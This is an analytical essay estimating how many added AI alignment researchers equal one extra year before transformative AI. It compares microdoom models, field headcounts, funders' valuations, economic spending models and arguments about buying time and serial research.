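# How many alignment researchers is a year of AI timeline worth?

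## What it means to trade a year for researchers

Some work meant to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer may also make it arrive sooner. For example, a campaign of talks, courses and fellowships about the dangers of AI might, over a few years, draw 50 people into AI safety research who would otherwise have done something else. It might also convince a wider audience that AI matters, and some of them might go on to found AI companies, work for them or invest in them. If powerful AI arrived two weeks earlier as a result, whether the campaign was worth it would depend on whether gaining the 50 researchers outweighed losing the two weeks. People in AI safety ask the same question about their own history, since some of them suspect that early warnings about AI helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI.

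Weighing 50 researchers against two weeks requires an exchange rate, the number of added researchers who would lower the chance of a catastrophe as much as one more year would. If a year is worth 1,000 researchers, two weeks are worth about 38, and the campaign did slightly more good than harm. If a year is worth 5,000, two weeks are worth about 192, and the campaign did more harm than good. Both rates are invented to illustrate that the verdict on the campaign depends on the rate. Anyone who approves or disapproves of such a campaign has assumed a rate, even if they haven't written it down.

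### The terms

The year here is a year before transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters and modellers often use other milestones. For example, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, builds its argument around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. AGI could exist for some time before it changed the world that much, so a date forecast for one milestone can't be used for the other. Some dangers could also come before either milestone. 80,000 Hours points out that a narrower system that excelled at biotechnology could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

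Strictly defined, alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The head counts behind most of the models use a broader definition. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) uses both "AI safety" and "AI alignment" to mean work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and excludes nearer-term problems such as biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. Under this definition, a "researcher" is anyone who does this work, including engineers and policy analysts.

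An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, but writers disagree about which events count as one. 80,000 Hours includes human extinction and any equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds no uniform usage. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that people in the industry quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of catastrophe. Some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The choice of definition affects the exchange rate because a year of delay might greatly reduce the risk of one of these outcomes but barely reduce the risk of another. Any estimate of the rate therefore has to measure the year and the researcher against the same catastrophe.

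Small changes in this probability can be measured in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 10,000 microdooms make one percentage point. The unit is absolute, so a fall in risk from 70 to 69 per cent and a fall from 2 to 1 per cent both count as 10,000 microdooms, although the second halves the risk and the first reduces it only slightly. An estimate in microdooms therefore depends on the estimator's view of the overall risk, and those views differ widely. Axios cites the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent and Yann LeCun, of AMI Labs, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of this disagreement cancels in the exchange rate between years and researchers. If a year and a researcher each remove a fixed share of the risk, doubling the risk doubles both effects and leaves their ratio unchanged.

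The distinction between marginal and average value causes more trouble. The average value of a researcher is the effect of the whole field divided by the number of people in it. The marginal value is the effect of adding one more person to the existing field. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a short forum post, calculates an average. Its central estimate is that five years of the field's work has a 50 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. Dividing that expected benefit of 25,000 microdooms among 2,500 researchers gives 10 microdooms each.

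Researcher number 2,501 may add less than the average of 10 microdooms. If the field's total effect grows with the square root of its size, the next person adds half the average, or 5 microdooms. If it grows with the logarithm, the next person adds about an eighth of the average. A campaign adds people to an existing field, so the relevant figure is the marginal value, which may be several times smaller than the average.

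### The ratio

With these terms in place the basic formula is short:

exchange rate = (fall in risk from one more year before TAI) ÷ (fall in risk from one more researcher)

If one more year before TAI lowered the risk by one percentage point (10,000 microdooms), and one more researcher lowered it by 10 microdooms, the exchange rate would be 1,000 researchers for one year of delay. An action that adds *n* researchers and brings TAI forward by *t* years lowers the risk on balance if *n* is greater than the rate times *t*.

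Both effects in the formula are marginal, so the rule suits small changes. The tenth extra year may do much less than the first, and the ten-thousandth extra researcher almost certainly does less than the tenth. A rate of 1,000 researchers per year therefore doesn't imply that a decade is worth 10,000 researchers.

The formula also assumes that an extra researcher does some good. In a comment under the post on expected utility gain, the post's author expects some people's safety work to be net negative and adds that everyone seems to disagree about whose. As the benefit of an extra researcher approaches zero, the exchange rate grows without limit. A very high rate can therefore mean either that time is very valuable or that extra researchers achieve almost nothing, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

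### Fixing the units

"One more researcher" could mean one person working full time on AI safety for one year (a researcher-year), or one person doing so from now until TAI. If TAI is ten years away, a recruit who stays in the field supplies ten researcher-years, so a rate of 1,000 researchers is the same as a rate of 10,000 researcher-years. If TAI is three years away, the same recruit supplies only three. Two people who agree on everything else can therefore quote rates that differ by a factor of ten because they are using different units, and last year's rate can stop holding because TAI is now closer.

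The year is similarly ambiguous, because the delay could come early or late. Developers could slow down now, so that AI systems of today's strength remain the best available for an extra twelve months, or they could continue at full speed and then stop for twelve months just before TAI. TAI comes a year later in both cases, but an early delay gives the extra time to the field at its present size, while a late one gives it to whatever the field has become by then and lets researchers experiment on systems much closer to the ones they worry about. McAleese expected this to make the work more tractable, since AI architectures would probably come to resemble the one used in the first AGI. A model that puts a value on a year without specifying when it comes leaves out a choice that may matter as much as any of its inputs.

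The value of an extra researcher also depends on who it is, because research output is very uneven. McAleese fitted Lotka's law, a formula in which the number of authors falls steeply as the number of publications per author rises, to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. The fitted curve has about 80 people with one post, 16 with two, 6 with three, and a few very prolific authors. McAleese acknowledges that posts are a poor measure of progress, but the shape of the curve is probably right, and it implies that the mean researcher is much more productive than the typical one. Recruiting one exceptional person may be worth more than recruiting twenty ordinary ones.

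Some estimates avoid the problem by choosing a narrower unit. The calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (April 2026) estimates the value of one additional early-career researcher, accounting for the chance that someone else would have done the job anyway. That chance matters because a recruit who takes a post that an equally good applicant would have filled adds little to the field, however valuable the post. The calculator's author warns that several of the built-in numbers are probably wrong, so its choice of unit is the useful part.

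A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* writes that the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah might be a hundred times better than anyone else and still have no hope of solving the alignment problem alone, whereas a whole organisation might manage it. On that view, the value of one more person depends heavily on who their colleagues are, which a smooth curve relating headcount to progress doesn't capture.

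A donor who could either hire researchers or pay for something that delays TAI needs the rate in dollars, which is the number of researcher-years multiplied by the cost of each. If a researcher-year costs $300,000, for example, 10,000 of them cost $3 billion, provided that there are suitable people to hire. The cost is well above a salary because it includes managers, offices and, for technical work, computing. It also varies with the kind of work. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* puts the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation at 34 employees and probably more than $20 million a year, which is nearly $600,000 per employee.

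### How many people there are

The size of the field affects both the value of an extra researcher and the value of an extra year. McAleese writes that the value of marginal work is proportional to how neglected the area is, so adding one person to a field of 400 matters more than adding one to a field of 1,100. A larger field also gets more work done in an extra year.

McAleese made the 2022 estimate by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each worked full time on AI safety. The guesses were based on staff pages, conversations with employees, publication records and LinkedIn. They are full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half the week count as one. The table gave 277 technical researchers and 86 non-technical ones, for a total of 363 with a range from 140 to 761. McAleese rounded the three figures to 300, 100 and 400. The models usually use the rounded 400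 without the range, even though the top of the range is more than five times the bottom.

Mauricio, a reader of the post, argued that the count of non-technical researchers should be about 55, because several of the listed institutes did little work on AI safety. Another reader, Thomas Kwa, noticed that many of the supposedly independent authors on the Alignment Forum had jobs at organisations elsewhere in the table. McAleese revised the numbers in response to both. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also arrived at about 400, updating 80,000 Hours' previous figure of 300.

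The usual figure for the number of people working in AI safety in 2025 is 1,100. It comes from McAleese's follow-up, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts 604 technical people at 67 active organisations and 500 non-technical people at 49. "Researcher" is a very loose term for this group, since the non-technical list includes campaigners at Pause AI, grantmakers at Open Philanthropy and 50 staff at the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for another 75 people across the two lists.

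Commenters on the 2025 analysis suggested that it counted too few people at one organisation and too many at another. A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the total covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while plenty of academics do the same work without the label. The center itself had about 18 technical people, where McAleese had put 10. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people McAleese had counted there did work relevant to TAI.

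The two counts also differ in coverage. The largest entry in 2022 was a group of 80 independent researchers, students and others outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 tables have no such entry. On the other hand, McAleese counted 4 people at the Leverhulme Centre in 2022 and 25 in 2025. The field clearly grew a great deal between the two dates, but the increase from 400 to 1,100 combines growth with changes in coverage, so the exact multiple is unreliable.

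Only looser figures are available for 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI, a wider set of problems that includes a small group using AI to seize power. The post on expected utility gain uses an estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 safety researchers, based on several conversations in which people named similar numbers.

A more careful count may follow. In spring 2026, MATS, which trains new safety researchers, paid a contractor to map every organisation in the field and estimate its staff and spending. The contractor noted why the total is so hard to pin down. One person held senior positions at four organisations, and the contractor, who had worked on AI safety for weeks, was not in any organisation's headcount. One charity for young researchers also devoted only part of its effort to AI, perhaps 10 to 25 per cent.

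### The parts of a full model

A headcount and a formula are not enough to give a rate. The bottom of the ratio depends on how quickly progress rises with the number of people working and, for early recruits, on how many later researchers they bring in. The top is harder to estimate because an extra year gives researchers time, may change the chance per month of a catastrophe (the hazard), and lets governments and companies prepare, but also leaves the world without the benefits of TAI and exposed to other dangers for longer. If AI systems come to do most of the alignment research, the number of human researchers will matter much less, and a year close to TAI may contain far more work than a year now. Judging a particular action, such as the campaign, also requires knowing the date shift, which is how far the action moved the arrival of TAI. The two weeks in the example were an assumption,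 and for an actual campaign nobody can observe when TAI would have arrived without it.

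## What one more researcher is worth

Several people have estimated how much one more AI safety researcher lowers the risk of catastrophe. Their estimates range from about a hundredth of a microdoom to nearly 300 microdooms. Much of that spread comes from different guesses about how much risk the field can remove, which nobody has measured. Some comes from differences in what the calculations count, which are easier to fix.

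### The microdoom model

The simplest calculation appeared on the discussion sites Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Its author calls it extremely naive and assumes the existential risk from AI is above 20 per cent. The inputs are the number of people working on AI safety now, an "ideal" number, and the percentage points of risk that a field of the ideal size would remove. The calculation assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk.

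With 350 people now, an ideal field of 100,000 and 20 points of removable risk, the model gives 49 microdooms for one added career. A one-line formula reproduces this:

0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0000496

The first logarithm, about 0.00285, is the field's proportional growth when one person joins. The second, about 11.5, is the field's total growth from one person to 100,000, measured on the same logarithmic scale. Dividing the first by the second gives the new person's share of that growth, and multiplying that share by 20 percentage points gives just under 50 microdooms.

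The value of adding one more person is almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the field. With the 1,100 people counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the same formula gives 16 microdooms. One commenter noticed that its author kept revising past years' counts upwards, and inferred that the true current figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, which would reduce the 16 to between 8 and 11. The analysis also estimates that technical staff are growing by 21 per cent a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, the value of an added career would fall by about a sixth every year.

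The size of the ideal field is the least certain input, but it matters little. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million only lowers the original estimate from 49 microdooms to 35. Where the 20 points start matters more. The model counts them from the first researcher onwards, which implies that the first 350 people have already removed about 10 of them. That seems like a lot. If all 20 points still lay ahead, between 350 people and 100,000, an added career would be worth about 100 microdooms.

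A second version assumes that impact follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people achieve far more than everyone else. Here, 10 per cent of the people have 90 per cent of the impact. This version also assumes that the existing 350 people together remove 10 percentage points of risk, or 100,000 microdooms, which gives a mean of 286 each. The median person removes only 31, and someone at the 90th percentile removes 269, so more than nine people in ten fall below the mean. The published percentiles imply a tail so heavy that the best single person might supply a third or more of the field's effect.

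Someone recruiting strangers should in principle use the mean, since any of them might be exceptional. But a campaign that recruits 50 people will usually get much less than 50 times the mean, because usually none of the 50 is exceptional. Recruiters also usually know something about the candidates. A commenter on another career estimate pointed out that a person with published research and a place in a top PhD programme has a much higher expected impact than someone without them.

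The estimates of 286 and 49 microdooms differ mainly because the 286 is an average over the people already in the field, while the 49 is the value of the next person. The logarithmic version, which gives the 49, has almost the same average as the other version. In it, 350 people have removed 10.2 percentage points of risk, or 291 microdooms each.

In the post's third version, each added researcher reduces risk by the same amount. If going from 350 people to 10,000 removed 10 percentage points of risk, each added person would remove about 10 microdooms.

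### From the average to the next person

A career spreadsheet posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 had the same problem. Its author wanted to know how pessimistic someone would have to be for a career in AI safety to no longer seem worthwhile, so the spreadsheet had a column for each of several sets of opinions. One input, which a commenter quoted as 10 per cent, was the chance that the alignment community averts a disaster that would otherwise happen. The spreadsheet divided that chance by the expected number of people in the field to get the impact of one career.

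The commenter objected that this gives the average value, not the marginal one. They preferred to assume that each doubling of the field's cumulative quality-adjusted effort removes some percentage of the risk. If each doubling removed 5 to 10 per cent, the results would be a bit smaller than the spreadsheet's.

The spreadsheet's author accepted the point and added a correction. The user estimates how much of its effect the community would lose if it were half the size, and the spreadsheet fits a curve on which each researcher adds a small, fixed percentage less than the one before. If the loss would be 30 per cent, the next researcher is worth 38 per cent of the average one. If it would be 10 per cent, the next researcher is worth only about 5 per cent of the average.

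This correction depends on the shape of the curve as well as on the answer to the question. In the microdoom model, half of a 350-person field would achieve 88 per cent of the whole field's effect, and the next person would be worth 17 per cent as much as the average researcher. With the same 88 per cent, the spreadsheet's curve puts the next person at 7 per cent. People who agree about the effect of halving the field could therefore still differ by more than a factor of two about the value of adding one person.

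Another commenter thought the correction was a nitpick and doubted that anyone could write down a realistic curve relating talent to progress, since it might have odd bends and even stretches of increasing returns. The same commenter suggested that an organisation might solve alignment where Chris Olah alone could not, in which case the person who completes the team is worth far more than the average. But the commenter gave no evidence that the field is at such a point, and diminishing returns seem the better default for a field of a thousand or more people spread across many organisations.

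### The calculators of 2026

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* has the most detailed calculator, which a first-year university student built with the help of an AI model to choose between AI safety and entrepreneurship. It multiplies the probability of an AI catastrophe by the share of that risk that one career removes and by the chance that nobody equally good would have filled the job.

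The imagined recruit graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives. New researchers produce less than experienced ones, so the student counts the first two years at 30 per cent of the field's average output and the next two at 70 per cent, which gives 1.7 years of average-quality work. The field's total is roughly 15,000 such years. The student assumes that each doubling of that total removes 5 per cent of the risk. This figure comes from a comment on the 2022 spreadsheet that 5 to 10 per cent was a supposition, and four years later the low end had become a default setting. The student admits that nobody has measured it, and that the recruit's 30 per cent chance of adding something a replacement wouldn't have is also a judgement call.

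To convert risk into lives, the student counts the roughly 8 billion people alive now and half of the 165 billion who might be born later, because a catastrophe might not be permanent. With that total of about 90 billion people, the career saves about 3,400 lives in expectation. At $4,000 a life, the approximate price at charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, that comes to $13.6 million. Matching the career with donations would take more, about $5.1 million for each year worked, because some of the people the donations save would have been saved by AGI anyway or would die in the catastrophe.

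Dividing 3,400 lives by 90 billion gives 0.04 microdooms, and multiplying the listed inputs directly gives about 0.02. The microdoom model's estimate of 49 is more than a thousand times larger than either. On the listed inputs, each doubling removes 1.2 percentage points of risk in the microdoom model and less than 0.04 in the other, which explains a factor of 32. Another factor of 25 arises because the microdoom model compares one person with 350 people, while the other compares a short junior career with all the field's work. The rest comes from the discount for replaceability, which the microdoom model leaves out.

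The largest of these factors came from a mistake. The calculator's default risk of 0.75 per cent was supposed to be an estimate by Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but in May 2026 a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25 per cent. The student could not say where 0.75 had come from. Changing only this figure to 25 per cent multiplies the result by 33, to a little over one microdoom and about $450 million per career. The Samotsvety member thought the other parameters were about right. The student now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what a sceptic's assumptions imply.

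Michael Dickens wrote that the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm, for example by making AI easier to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole difficulty was getting the sign of the effect right, since even useless work takes up attention. The student suggested a 90 per cent chance that doubling the field removes 10 per cent of the risk and a 10 per cent chance that it adds as much, which only lowers the expected reduction in risk from 10 to 8 per cent. Dickens replied that explaining why past safety work did harm was more important than adjusting the inputs.

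The short LessWrong estimate that gave an average of 10 microdooms per researcher also has a pessimistic case, in which 20 years of work by 10,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 percentage point. That averages 0.01 microdooms each. The author converts both cases into life-years. In the pessimistic case, a year of research saves about one life, which a donor could do for £2,500. In the central case, a year of research is worth £62.5 million, or 25,000 times as much.

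### Putting a price on a researcher

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, took questions from the public in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023). One reader asked how much extra money in 2028 would be as good as one more full-time safety researcher starting immediately.

One respondent started with the cost of the least promising alignment researcher still worth funding, about $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, paying that for ever costs $1 million up front, which would grow to $1.6 million by 2028. The respondent therefore valued a researcher of about that quality at $1–2 million in 2028 money. They thought a decent number of people were worth ten times as much, and that a hundred times would be rare. Another respondent gave a 90 per cent interval of $500,000 to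 $10 million.

The calculation assumes the salary is paid forever, as the respondent acknowledged, but an actual career ends at retirement or when AI takes over the work. Seven years of salary would come to about $800,000 in 2028 money. More importantly, the $1.6 million is the cost of getting another such researcher, and the value of the researcher's work may be far higher.

NunoSempere (2026) argues in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, written some years before it was posted, that confusing value with price has inflated valuations in this area. Someone might value a pair of headphones at $6,000 but pay $500 because that is what they cost. Similarly, a funder choosing between ways of lowering existential risk should pay the lowest available price, whatever the lives at stake are worth.

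The prices NunoSempere collected are per basis point of risk, which is 0.01 percentage points or 100 microdooms. Linch, one of the fund's managers, had proposed paying $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had used a figure equivalent to $20 billion, apparently to compare the work with global health. The same career, at 16 microdooms, would be worth $16–160 million on Linch's figures and $3.2 billion on Open Philanthropy's, yet the fund could hire someone for about $1 million.

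NunoSempere also used the field's record to estimate the cost of reducing risk. The estimate assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had each worked for three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and had together reduced risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. The result was $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $27 million. At $100,000 a year, the median implies just under 0.4 microdooms per researcher-year, or about 4 over a ten-year career. This is again an average, so the next researcher probably reduces risk by less.

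### Jones on what society should spend

The economist Charles Jones approaches the problem from the other end and asks how much a whole country should pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and supposes that it brings a single risk of extinction about ten years from now. People can give up some consumption before then to make the risk smaller. If *s* is the share of GDP they should spend,

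*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = responsiveness of risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which is 180 years of average consumption. If the risk is 1 per cent, and spending 1 per cent more reduces it by a relative 0.01 per cent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

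In the full model, half of the 1 per cent risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent, but in a third of them it is zero because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. Gilson (2026), writing for Jones's business school at Stanford, puts 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; an OOM is a factor of ten) compares such sums with global AI safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024.

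These figures are a poor guide to the value of a researcher, because Jones assumes money is extraordinarily ineffective at reducing risk. In Jones's model, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, so each microdoom costs about $12 billion. If a $1 million career removes 16 microdooms, each one costs about $60,000. Diminishing returns don't explain the gap, since on Jones's curve the first dollar is only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar of the $31 trillion.

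The March 2025 version also seems to have a mistake in its units. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent for ten years costs 158 per cent of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to include ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of its cost. With all ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the corrected formula gives about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Large budgets are therefore still defensible for someone who thinks the risk is that high, but the claim that a 1 per cent risk is enough holds only if the spending is more effective or future people are given some weight.

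*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It finds that even at Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. That is the value of removing the risk completely, whether or not any amount of research could do so, and so it can't be used to price a researcher.

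### An illustrative rate

Suppose, for illustration, that one more year before TAI would reduce risk by one percentage point. At 16 microdooms per career, that year would be worth about 630 additional careers. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Microdooms per career | Careers equal to one year |
|---|---:|---:|
| None: 1,100 people, 20 removable points, ideal field of 100,000 | 16 | 630 |
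| Field of 350 people | 50 | 200 |
| Field of 3,000 people | 6 | 1,700 |
| Only 5 removable points | 4 | 2,500 |
| Ideal field of 10 million | 11 | 890 |
| All 20 points still ahead | 40 | 250 |
| 30 per cent chance that a recruit isn't replaceable | 5 | 2,100 |
| Median recruit, with the Pareto version's inequality | 1.7 | 5,800 |
| A year removes only 0.1 points | 16 | 63 |

At 630 careers per year, bringing TAI forward by two weeks cancels the benefit of 24 careers, so a campaign that recruits 50 people but causes that speedup still does net good. With 5 removable points instead of 20, the two weeks cancel the benefit of 96 careers, and the same campaign does net harm. The value of the year matters just as much, because the rate is proportional to it, but none of these calculators estimates it.

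## Converting a year into researcher-years

The rates in the table above depend on a guess about how much risk an extra year removes. Counting the work people would do in that year avoids this guess. If TAI comes a year later, each of the 1,100 people in the field gets another year of safety work, so the delay is worth 1,100 researcher-years. If TAI is five years away, 220 recruits who stay in the field until then would add the same amount of work.

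The size of the risk doesn't affect this comparison, because an hour of safety research should reduce the risk equally whether it comes from a recruit or from a delay. But the conversion leaves out any other effects a year's delay might have, good or bad. It also assumes that twice as many people get twice as much done.

### The case for buying time

*Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022), a forum post by Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, argues that if everyone in the field benefits from a delay, someone who can cause even a short one may do more good that way than by doing research. The three had been encouraging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but now thought that about half of alignment researchers should be trying to delay AGI, up from roughly 20 per cent.

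Most of their methods involve persuasion. Safety researchers would talk to staff at AI companies, organise conferences with them, and write papers that test theoretical worries with experiments. They would also build tests that might lead a company to hold back a dangerous model. The three preferred delays just before AGI, when there would be the most safety researchers and they would know the most.

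They also thought that talent for alignment research is much more unequal than talent for buying time. They guessed that the best alignment researchers are worth more than 50 to 100 times as much as the median one. A median researcher who delays AGI by a day also gives the best researchers an extra day to work.

A commenter called Emrik put the argument into symbols. Suppose someone does an average amount of alignment work, *x* per year, and TAI is *n* years away. By working on alignment until then, they contribute *x* × *n*. If they could instead delay TAI by *m* years, each of the *p* people in the field would have that much longer to work, which adds up to *x* × *m* × *p*. The *x* cancels, so buying time is better if

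*m* × *p* > *n*

With 300 people in the field and ten years to go, the person would have to delay TAI by 12 days. With 1,100 people and five years, 40 hours would be enough.

These thresholds are for someone with average output. In the Pareto version of the microdoom model, the median researcher achieves about a ninth as much as the mean, so the 40-hour threshold falls to about four hours. Someone with 50 times the average output would need to delay TAI by 83 days, and should probably stick to research.

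The inequality doesn't show whether anyone can delay AGI by forty hours. In a footnote, Larsen and colleagues estimated that an hour of a researcher's time could buy 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research, though they were still revising the estimate. With 300 average researchers, one person who worked on delaying AGI for a year would delay it by two to six days. Emrik at first called the multiplication probably the most important thing they had read on the forum, but later became much less optimistic about buying time.

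### 300 people against 30,000

Linch Zhang, of the Long-Term Future Fund, partly agreed with the post but gave a rough calculation against it. Zhang estimated that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to make AI more capable, so one person's share of the alignment effort is 100 times their share of the effort that determines AI timelines. On this view, buying time makes sense only for someone who is 100 times better at it than at alignment research.

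Emrik replied that the number of people on the other side cancels out. An average researcher among 300 does about 0.3 per cent of the alignment work, so spending a year buying time instead is equally valuable if it delays TAI by 0.3 per cent of a year. Zhang answered that this delay gets harder to achieve as more people have a stake in AI. AI companies would willingly adopt a cheap method of alignment, but they would resist a request to stop, and so would everyone whose livelihood depends on further progress. Emrik accepted the point but noted that a larger AI industry also contains more people whom a good argument could persuade.

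Emrik and Zhang are both right, because Emrik is talking about how long a delay has to be to break even and Zhang is talking about how hard it is to cause. Suppose the date depends only on the total amount of capabilities work, and all 30,000 people contribute equally. If one of them stops working for the ten years before TAI, progress slows by one part in 30,000 and TAI comes about three hours later. The break-even delay over ten years was 12 days, which is 100 times longer. Someone who wants to buy time would therefore have to cancel the work of 100 capabilities researchers to do as much good as they would by joining the alignment field.

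The estimate by Larsen and colleagues implies that each person would cancel the work of 150 to 500. That isn't absurd, because one person can influence many others at once. A test result that leads a company to hold back a model for a month could slow thousands of people. A decision to publish less slows everyone who would have used the results. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a trick in Google's paper on its PaLM language model that reportedly made training 15 per cent faster. But most attempts at persuasion probably achieve nothing, and the few successes have to make up for them.

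Counting each person's effort equally could also be wrong in the other direction, because AI progress depends on computing power as well as people. If removing 1 per cent of the people slows progress by only half a per cent, one person's absence delays TAI by an hour and a half instead of three hours, and Zhang's factor becomes 200.

The ratio also depends heavily on who is counted. Max Clarke, another commenter, thought only about 30 people were at the frontier of alignment and 3,000 at the frontier of capabilities. That is still 100 to 1, but the other 270 alignment people would each have only about 11 capabilities researchers to persuade. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, or about 330 to 1. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, argues that very little of the field's work is directly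 about aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Counting only the people who do that work would raise the ratio further. Yet comparing Clarke's 3,000 with the 1,100 people in the 2025 count gives less than 3 to 1. Zhang's 100 is a reasonable middle figure, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

The same arithmetic applies to recruiting capabilities researchers into safety. If one of the 30,000 moves to safety for ten years, safety gains ten researcher-years directly. The three-hour delay gives the other 300 safety researchers another tenth of a researcher-year in total. Almost all of the benefit comes from the recruit's own safety work, unless they were unusually important to AI progress.

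Attempts to delay TAI could also speed it up. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, considered some kinds of buying time a top candidate for their own work, but expected most people who followed the post's advice to make things worse. Habryka argued that telling people how powerful and dangerous AGI will be mostly makes them want to help build it. Habryka also thought that talented people who joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly sped up AGI.

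Even a modest chance of such a backfire removes much of the expected benefit. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of delaying TAI by 40 days and a 40 per cent chance of bringing it forward by 40 days. The expected delay is eight days, below the 12-day threshold.

### Researchers who don't add up

These calculations all treat the work of 300 people as 300 times the work of one. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, thinks this is badly wrong. Soares says alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Almost every talented newcomer with a vision of their own starts in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the best-known alignment researchers, have research programmes that don't help each other, and adding John Wentworth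 doesn't speed up either of them. Soares thinks assistants and good support might double the speed of one such person, but has tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, and none worked.

Soares illustrates the problem with a deliberately crude example in which every leading researcher's approach would succeed, but only after they had pursued it for 30 years. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first person started, however many others join later, so no number of extra researchers can replace a year.

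In another of Soares's examples, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of those in parallel, for instance with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 are four lines of work that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 of the parallel years. Soares uses this example to argue against researchers who defend work that speeds up AI by saying that it helps alignment even more.

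But serial work makes an extra year valuable only when there is a fair chance of finishing the work in time. In the example, extending the available time from 24 to 25 years lets the 25-year lines of work succeed. If AGI is only five years away, they fail with or without one more year.

Computer scientists have a formula for this kind of limit, called Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to people working with AI agents. If a share *s* of a job is serial and *N* workers can divide the rest, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

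1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

If a tenth of the job is serial, nine workers are 5 times as fast as one, and 100 workers are 9.2 times as fast. No number of workers can be more than 10 times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also cites Brooks's law, under which adding people to a late project increases the communication burden with the square of their number. It also mentions a more hopeful rule, Gustafson's law, under which extra workers can take on more problems in the same time even if they can't finish one problem sooner. That may suit a field with many separate questions.

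Several readers objected to Soares's assumption that all paths are equally long. One of them assumed instead that each path has the same chance of succeeding in every year and takes 30 years on average. The first of four independent paths then succeeds after an average of 7.5 years, and the first of 30 after an average of one year, so researchers who ignore each other are on average exactly as fast as researchers who share the work perfectly. Soares had already conceded that adding people helps at least a little when paths differ in length.

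A more plausible version adds a minimum time to each path. If each path takes ten years plus a random period averaging 20, the first success takes 30 years on average with one path, 15 with four, and 11 with 20. Going from 20 paths to 100 saves less than a year more, so early recruits help a lot and later ones very little.

The other main reply is that a larger field is more likely to include someone exceptional, though how much this helps depends on how unequal talent is. If research ability follows a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the expected ability of the best of *N* people grows roughly as *N* to the power 1/α. With α = 2, the best researcher in a field four times as large is twice as good on average. With α close to 1, the best researcher is nearly four times as good. If talent were distributed like height, the best researcher in the larger field would be hardly any better.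 The gain is also probably smaller if the most gifted and motivated people joined first, because newcomers would then be less likely to be exceptional than the people already in the field.

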